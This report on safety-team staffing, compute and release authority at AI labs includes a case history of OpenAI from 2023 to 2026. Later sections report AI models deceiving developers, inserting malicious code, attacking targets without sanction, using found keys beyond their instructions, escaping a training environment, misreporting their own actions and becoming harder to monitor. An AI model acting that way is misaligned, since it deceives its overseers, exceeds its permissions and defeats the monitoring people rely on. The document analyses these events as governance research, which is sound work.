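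Thiokol's engineers were worried about a known part with a known job, while an alignment researcher may be unable to say which piece of a model is dangerous or how it would fail. But a lab can run a model thousands of times before release, which NASA couldn't do with a shuttle. The pressure at NASA came mostly from its own launch schedule, so the case is weak evidence of how a close rival changes such decisions. It is more informative about formal rights. NASA wanted Thiokol's approval before it would launch, which gave the company something close to a veto, but Thiokol's managers held that power, not its engineers.

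## The staffing and formal authority of safety work

Safety staff at the AI labs may only be able to advise, like Thiokol's engineers, or they may hold a veto. The labs have mostly published their rules on who decides about a release, but much less about how many people and how much computing power they give to safety.

### How many people work on safety

The most useful recent estimate comes from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which put the number of full-time safety staff at four labs at about 373, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. Olson called the estimate rough. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at the other two labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to publish regular counts of their safety staff.

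The share of employees who work on safety depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. Suppose 136 of a lab's 4,000 employees, or 3.4 percent, are alignment researchers and testers. Counting 120 security engineers as well raises the share to 6.4 percent, adding 44 policy staff raises it to 7.5 percent, and adding 180 people who moderate content and deal with misuse raises it to 12 percent. The misuse staff clearly belong in the count, since they reduce harm from the lab's own models. Security engineers belong in it only if they protect the model's weights, rather than unrelated systems such as payroll. Some policy staff may not belong in it, because they may spend their time lobbying against safety laws.

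Safety staff can also become a smaller share of the workforce while their number grows. Days after Olson's column, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If the lab in the example doubled its workforce and hired a quarter more alignment researchers and testers, their share would drop from 3.4 percent to 2.1. Much of the labs' hiring is in sales. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17 to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Epoch AI points out that job postings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. Salespeople don't train models, so comparing safety staff with research staff alone would be more informative.

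*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead counts publications. By that measure, OpenAI was improving and did better than its reputation, which is that both it and Google DeepMind devote a smaller share of their resources to safety than Anthropic does. But the analysis compares blog posts from OpenAI and Anthropic with an index of Google DeepMind's papers, and the three labs' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly do. The count also misses unpublished testing, which can be extensive.

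Headcounts are becoming less informative because AI does more of the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic released in September, the company's model Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Automated monitors check what Anthropic's AI agents have done and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Two or three employees could read that many, so the quality of the monitoring depends much more on how well the software ranks the transcripts than on the number of reviewers.

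### How much computing power safety gets

Anthropic appears to be the only one of the five labs to have published a measurement of how much of its computing power goes to safety research. It reported about 6 percent for the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. OpenAI's better-known figure of 20 percent was a pledge made in 2023. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how labs allocate computing power, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the same figures.

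One week is a short sample, and a large training run could lower the safety team's share without taking any chips from it. Anthropic also cautioned, as IT之家 reports, that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure the company's overall effort. That is reasonable, though it also suits the company. A share of 6 percent could mean that safety researchers had all the chips they wanted, or that they spent the week waiting for chips. A record of how much computing power they asked for and didn't get would help show which was true, but no lab publishes one.

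If regulators or rivals judge labs by the share of their work that goes to safety, labs will have a reason to relabel other work as safety. Some work, such as stopping a model from cheating on coding tasks, makes the model both safer and more useful, so it could be counted as either safety or capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to resist such relabeling. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than count work that speeds up AI as safety. They also exclude activities that use little computing power, which keeps the rule simple but makes it useless for measuring how much thought a lab gives to safety.

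A safety team can get more chips only if customers or other researchers get fewer. If a lab gives 60 percent of its computing power to customers, 34 percent to capabilities research and 6 percent to safety, doubling the safety share would take a tenth of the customers' computing power or more than a sixth of the capabilities researchers'. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models this choice during a period of very rapid AI progress. Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it delays the services that customers would get from better models. Taking them from customers doesn't change when new abilities arrive. Which option gives up less depends on how much customers stand to gain once the period is over.

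In one version of Gan's model, going at full speed leads to catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Taking chips from customers, mostly early on, cuts that to 51 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the same policy cuts it to 14 percent. The rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. If the model is right, a safety team could get most of the benefit without a conflict with capabilities researchers, although the sales department would object. The percentages depend on assumptions about how fast computing power produces safety knowledge, which nobody has measured.

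### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, safety staff write reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior company staff, reviews these reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides and may accept a risk that the group advised against.

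Higher up, the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even one the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. Sam Altman can't reverse the committee's decisions, which makes this the strongest formal veto at any of the three labs. But the committee's members have other jobs and depend largely on OpenAI's staff to tell them what is wrong with a model. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he couldn't say whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

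Anthropic's rules center on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for releases and further development. The officer is also responsible for approving relevant decisions to develop or release a model.

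Formally, this gives the officer a veto. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and nothing in it stops the chief executive from replacing the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but Kaplan is also among the people most invested in the company's research.

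The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, learn of the decision afterward. They also receive the report and the staff's criticism of it, so an expert whose objection failed can expect the directors to see it. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous. The chief executive can't reverse a veto alone, but the veto applies only if someone decides that the argument played a major role, and the policy doesn't say who.

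Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it has to approve the reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A special share held by the founders will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This seems a fair description of its ordinary work. Trustees who can change the board might well stop a reckless chief executive over a year or two, but they would be much too slow to stop a launch that is days away.

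Google DeepMind gives the fewest details. Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, staff test models for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels, they must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept that argument before the model's general release. An earlier version of the framework named several councils that might do this, including one led by Shane Legg, the lab's co-founder and chief AGI scientist. The framework has no rule on whether the chief executive can overrule such a body, or on when Google's board hears of a dispute. Google aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company hasn't managed to reduce.

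| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Safety staff | Internal experts | Testing and safety staff |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, and usually outside experts | Not specified |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Can stop a release the executives want | The foundation's safety committee | The board; in one situation, the trust too | Not specified |
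| Hears about it | The foundation's safety committee | The board, the trust and at least 200 employees | Governments, for some serious risks |

None of these rules gives the people who run the tests a veto. Their influence depends on what they write and who has to read it. Anthropic's requirement that at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report may therefore matter as much as the officer's signature, because those employees would know if the chief executive ignored a clear warning.

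All three companies can also rewrite their rules. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the policy is so flexible that it depends mainly on trusting the people who apply it.

### What the law adds

Williams and Freund point out that the labs' own frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two American laws mostly require large developers to publish what the leading labs had already begun to publish voluntarily, and neither gives a safety team the right to block a release.

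SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, still helps safety staff because it requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. A manager who skips a promised test may therefore be breaking the law as well as a company rule. The ethics staff interviewed in 2023 found that a legal requirement could settle an argument with executives when little else did. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The fine is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion by Mowshowitz's account.

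The California law also protects some staff from dismissal. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to a superior in the company, and the lab may not punish them for it. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel and update their directors and officers quarterly on the reports it receives.

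This protects a tester who raises an alarm, but not a team that the company closes to cut costs. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably not have counted as protected staff, though other California law covers any employee who reports what looks like a violation. Anthropic's own policy is broader in one respect, because it protects anyone on the staff who reports a possible breach of it. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that employees could also make informal inquiries before deciding whether to report.

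New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The short deadline may help safety staff get information, since a lab can meet it only if someone is watching the logs and knows whom to call. The act has no whistleblower section, so staff have to rely on New York's general labor law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given safety teams a strong legal argument against a launch. The governor's amendments removed the ban.

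Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. An audit gives safety staff an outsider who asks for the records, though it gives them no vote. How much it helps them will depend on whether auditors check that a lab's procedures worked or only that the lab followed them. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review, but it covers only procedures.

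A review of that kind can miss flaws in the tests themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. An auditor could have found the delay, which Anthropic said had improved the tests, by checking the dates, but would have needed to understand the tests to notice the missing techniques. Anthropic responded partly by lengthening the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed staff to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

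The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed provisions on how a company organizes its safety work. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

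The code requires signatories to assign oversight of severe risks to the board or one of its committees. They must also make at least one senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, and that executive may not also run research or product development. The people with these duties must have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include staff being free to challenge decisions, risk assessors having enough independence to be unbiased, and nobody facing retaliation for giving the authorities well-founded information about severe risks.

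These provisions cover nearly everything safety staff say they lack, except a veto. Their weakness is the word "appropriate," which a lab can use whether it gives safety 6 percent of its chips or 1 percent. A regulator could not easily dispute either claim without figures from several labs, which is a good reason to want the labs to publish them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger part. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation also cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

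### Should safety staff be independent?

Advocates of independent safety staff start with incentives. A tester whose boss is responsible for the launch, and whose shares gain value if it goes well, has reasons to find the evidence reassuring. Anthropic applies this reasoning to the outside organizations that review its Risk Reports, which must have no financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Hardly any of the staff who draft the reports could meet these requirements.

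Some evidence on this side comes from the bank risk managers whose higher rank and pay were associated with smaller losses, and some comes from NASA's later history. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, again after managers had grown used to a known kind of damage. The investigators found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for funding. They recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding, which would decide on every exception to the technical rules and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

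The argument against a separate team is that it learns too little, too late. Alignment researchers who sit with the people training a model can notice a bad reward while there is still time to change it. A separate office may not see the model until it is finished, like the red-teamers in China who arrived after the design was fixed. Engineers may also stop thinking about safety if another department is paid to do it. And a reviewer who is blamed for accidents but not for delays will tend to ask for too much testing. In the worked example on testing time, such a reviewer would treat a week's delay as almost harmless and keep testing far past the best stopping point of 9.7 weeks.

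Both sides can be right, because testers inside the training team may find more flaws while a separate office may get more of the flaws it finds fixed. Suppose the inside testers learn of 70 percent of serious flaws but press for a repair in only half of those cases, since the launch is their own team's. They get 35 percent of serious flaws repaired. A separate office that learns of 40 percent and gets 90 percent of those repaired fixes 36 percent overall. If the testers stayed with the engineers but reported to someone outside the launch, and this preserved both the 70 percent discovery rate and the 90 percent repair rate, 63 percent of serious flaws would be repaired.

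The numbers are invented, and the arrangement may not work as well in practice, because engineers might tell a tester less once they know the tester reports elsewhere. Still, it seems a better aim than choosing between the two. It also fits the code of practice, which separates the executive in charge of monitoring risk from research but doesn't require the testers to move.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a version of this with outsiders. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that their access would be permanent, and in November Amodei wrote that the work had begun. If the arrangement lasts, they should get to know the company far better than a tester who gets a model for three working days. Anthropic also expects them to report incidents, but its description of the job includes no power to stop a release.

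## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026: a case history

AI labs differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about what gives a safety team influence. Fewer things vary when following one company over time. From 2023 to 2026, OpenAI sold the same kind of product and, apart from five days, had the same chief executive, Sam Altman. But its models and income changed enormously. Also, most of what outsiders know about its safety teams comes from former employees, reporters' unnamed sources or the company itself.

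### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike, who ran the company's alignment research, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to 20 percent and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In April 2026, the New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, citing four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own figure.

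The promise was so vague that staff would have struggled to prove that OpenAI had broken it. According to Fortune's sources, it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. It also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the company's total kept growing. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would be due 20, or 5 a year if the units were spread evenly over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and 300 in the second, the team's 5 units would fall from 5 percent of the total to 1.7 percent. A team that got 1 or 2 percent in its first year would be short if the units were spread evenly, but not if most were due in the fourth year.

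The refused requests are more telling than the percentages, because they show that the team wanted chips it didn't get.

### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The episode suggests that the board's formal authority gave it little power over the chief executive without the support of staff and investors. It isn't evidence of what happens when a board objects to a dangerous model, because a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety.

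The dispute also left the Superalignment team without its most senior advocate, Sutskever. He had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind. He lost his board seat and rarely came to the office afterwards.

### Leike's reasons for leaving

Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on social media that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

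OpenAI closed the team that week, less than a year into its four-year project, and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

Leike's account is first-hand, and it matches what several people told Fortune. But he was a party to the dispute, and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, within two weeks. He complained that OpenAI favored products over safety, and he did not accuse its leaders of doubting the danger. A year earlier, Altman had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The case therefore fits competitive pressure better than skepticism. However, Leike didn't mention rivals, and a company may favor products simply because they make money.

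Alignment researchers can benefit from working alongside the staff who train models, but the members of Leike's team no longer had leaders who could ask for chips for them, and many left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned four months earlier, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI risks had left. This was his own count, made from outside the company.

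### Two more closures and the departures of early 2026

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. He resigned in October 2024 because he wanted to be more independent and publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The company closed his team and reassigned its members.

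OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team the month before, to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed this team too and reassigned its six or seven members. Its head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganization, which is plausible for a team that small.

Neither team tested models before release, so their closures are weak evidence about who decides on a launch. They do suggest that safety teams outside the main research groups were easy to close, like ethics teams at other companies, which depended on the support of particular executives.

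Two other departures became public that February. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that people had told the chatbot very private things, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit them. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president for product policy, after she opposed a plan to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, not for her objections. She called the accusation false, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

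Hitzig and Beiermeister both objected to ways of making money from ordinary users, so their cases concern present harms more than catastrophic risk. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements Hitzig opposed.

### Treating Astra as critical

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models could do far more damage on their own, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused some work and slowed Astra down.

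This reversed the usual burden of proof. The ethics staff interviewed in 2023 generally had to show that a product would cause harm before anyone changed it, but OpenAI acted on Astra because its testers couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. The Preparedness Framework already called for safeguards at that level, so any leader who wanted to continue without slowing down would have had to argue against company policy. Outsiders don't know how much persuading OpenAI's leaders needed.

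The slowdown was brief. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about a month after the pause (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). The company limited the model's hacking abilities to defensive uses and planned to open the more advanced ones in stages through Daybreak, a program for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

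The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model, has about 50 pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI's tests covered whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users about its code. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also ran their own tests.

Even after all this testing, it was unclear how safe the model was. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On September 28, the UK institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that the model invented identities to deceive developers, slipped malicious code into open-source projects,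 and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

### The training pause of September 2026

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had taken actions nobody had asked for while searching US government websites over the summer. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the incidents. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys and used them to access data, all of which turned out to be public. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents took freely available information and posted it elsewhere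 on the internet.

These incidents did little harm and may not have been the main reason for the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to a separate event on September 20, when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. That escape is a better reason to stop training than a search agent posting public data in the wrong place.

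The evidence that the incidents happened is fairly good, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent them and warned the agencies involved. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI models, made the more serious claim that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that its site or databases were affected.

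Condon counts the September pause as the second in three months. Condon dates the first to July, after the disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's account puts the slowdown in August. Nobody was forcing the company to stop, and President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. This promise lets the staff who build the monitoring hold up every later model if OpenAI has to satisfy them first, but it gives safety staff no new authority if executives decide for themselves.

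### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

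*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done during a task. The combination is worse than either fault alone because inaccurate reports can hide the cases where the model oversteps. Suppose a model oversteps in 2 percent of tasks and hides half of those cases, so that users see a problem in 1 percent of tasks. If a later model oversteps in 4 percent and hides three quarters of those cases, users still see a problem in 1 percent of tasks, but the hidden cases have tripled from 1 percent to 3 percent.

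OpenAI made a sacrifice by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. The model was supposed to power ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson noticed users promising to switch to Anthropic.

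But OpenAI lost only the cancelled version and some of the post-training that went into it, not the far more expensive pretraining run. It planned to keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. Its customers also already had new products, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before the cancellation and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before.

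Jain's safety staff evidently wanted a model that did at least as well as the last one on these tests, and they got one. It is less clear who made the decision. Altman, the chief executive, may have accepted the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or the foundation's safety committee may have intervened. If Altman agreed with Jain, the safety staff had real power but no formal authority, and they could lose that power under the next chief executive or in the next close race with a competitor.

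The change from earlier cases at OpenAI is still striking. In April 2025 the company overruled testers who were uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Seventeen months later it blocked a more valuable launch, that of GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's bad behavior. The two cases are not quite comparable, because the Astra testers had measurements while the GPT-4o testers had only an impression.

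Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but that no private company should be making it, since a lab has strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market. He thinks a government should assess models and decide instead. That would reduce the pressure on a safety team, because executives would gain nothing by overruling it if a regulator could stop the launch anyway.

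### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (summarized in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust.

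The three replied a week later in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). The table draws on that letter and on the posts collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
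|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Jasmine Wang | Helped lead the work on safety cases | She had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |
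| Mikita Balesni | Alignment tests, and efforts to get labs to keep their models easy to monitor | He believes it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

OpenAI disputed their version. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak's statement conflicts with this, but he says OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal verbally, in a meeting with its head of safety, so there may be no document to settle the matter.

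Part of the dispute concerns a September 1 article in The Information about a technique in Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. Monitors catch bad behavior largely by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so a model that does more of its thinking in some other form is harder to check. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking the story and say it undermined their efforts to get labs to agree on limits. They also mention rumors that they had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised those rumors with them.

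Outsiders can't tell from this evidence why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. The researchers are defending themselves, but they made detailed claims under their own names that the company could contradict. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little. The three cases are also quite different, and a company could have an ordinary reason for one dismissal, such as an employee opening an executive's email, even by accident, and a bad reason for another.

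Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers on its Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said that he had removed anything sensitive from a document about safety before sending it to three outside researchers for comment, and that he had angered managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of the warning.

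Whatever the company's motive, the dismissals could make safety staff less effective. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Researchers who are unsure what is allowed will probably tell METR less than the rules permit. California's SB 53 doesn't help much here, because it protects staff who report a danger to the authorities or to a superior, but not those who report one to METR.

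Their letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The last request would be easy to grant and would help even if the company was right to dismiss all three people.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned at about the same time for his own reasons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch's coverage of his resignation reported no connection with the dismissals. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

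In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," his description of iterative deployment. He thought this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without the care he considered necessary.

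*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the staffer recommended learning from nuclear power plants. Plants have layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. Slow planning would also help with AI, but the safeguards' failures may be related. A capable model, unlike a reactor, sometimes looks for gaps in its own containment, and the method that gets it past one monitor may also get it past the others.

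OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI listed real changes but didn't answer the complaint about haste.

Robinson is a good witness on the launch process, since he helped prepare the documents that accompanied each release. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before his essay appeared does not contradict his criticism, because a company can stop a bad model at the last moment and still run its research so hastily that models escape during training. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as the former leader of transparency work on the safety team, so he may have known less about decisions made during training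 than about launches.

### Who leaves and who speaks

Staff who resign and publicly explain why are a self-selected group, so their statements can overrepresent critics. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff, of whom 40 think the company is reckless. Over a year, 30 percent of these critics and 5 percent of the others leave, which makes 12 critics and 8 others. If half of the departing critics and one in eight of the others publish their reasons, there will be six critical statements and one friendly one. About 86 percent of the public statements would be critical, although only 20 percent of the staff were.

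Fear of losing money can also keep former employees from criticizing a lab. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company stopped this after Vox reported it, and released former employees from most of the agreements. The pseudonymous essayist gwern notes that, as of July 2025, OpenAI could still forbid former staff to sell their shares. Few people would risk most of their savings to publish criticism, so leaving without criticizing the company is weak evidence that someone was content there.

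Public departures help show what happened in a particular dispute, especially when several people agree or the company confirms part of the story. But they are nearly useless for estimating how many safety staff are unhappy. Statements by people who stayed are better for that. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition on pacing AI, but the petition contained no complaint about OpenAI.

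### GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased models

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. For customers, the cancellation meant a delay of a month or so. Seven weeks is long enough to retrain a model's behavior, and OpenAI had said it would work on the faults, so the release doesn't show that the company had given in to pressure. The safety staff changed what the public got if OpenAI repaired the model and required it to pass, by the same standard, the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 did badly. If OpenAI lowered the standard, they only delayed the release.

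On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

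The article relied on unnamed people, and "many" could mean a dozen or several hundred. But some of them still worked at the labs, so the article is less skewed toward the views of departing staff. It is also consistent with the escapes that OpenAI itself had disclosed.

Keeping strong models internal would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face or the escape in September, so safety staff also need influence over training and internal use. The pauses in August and September are better evidence of such influence than the cancelled release.

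### Why OpenAI cancelled the release

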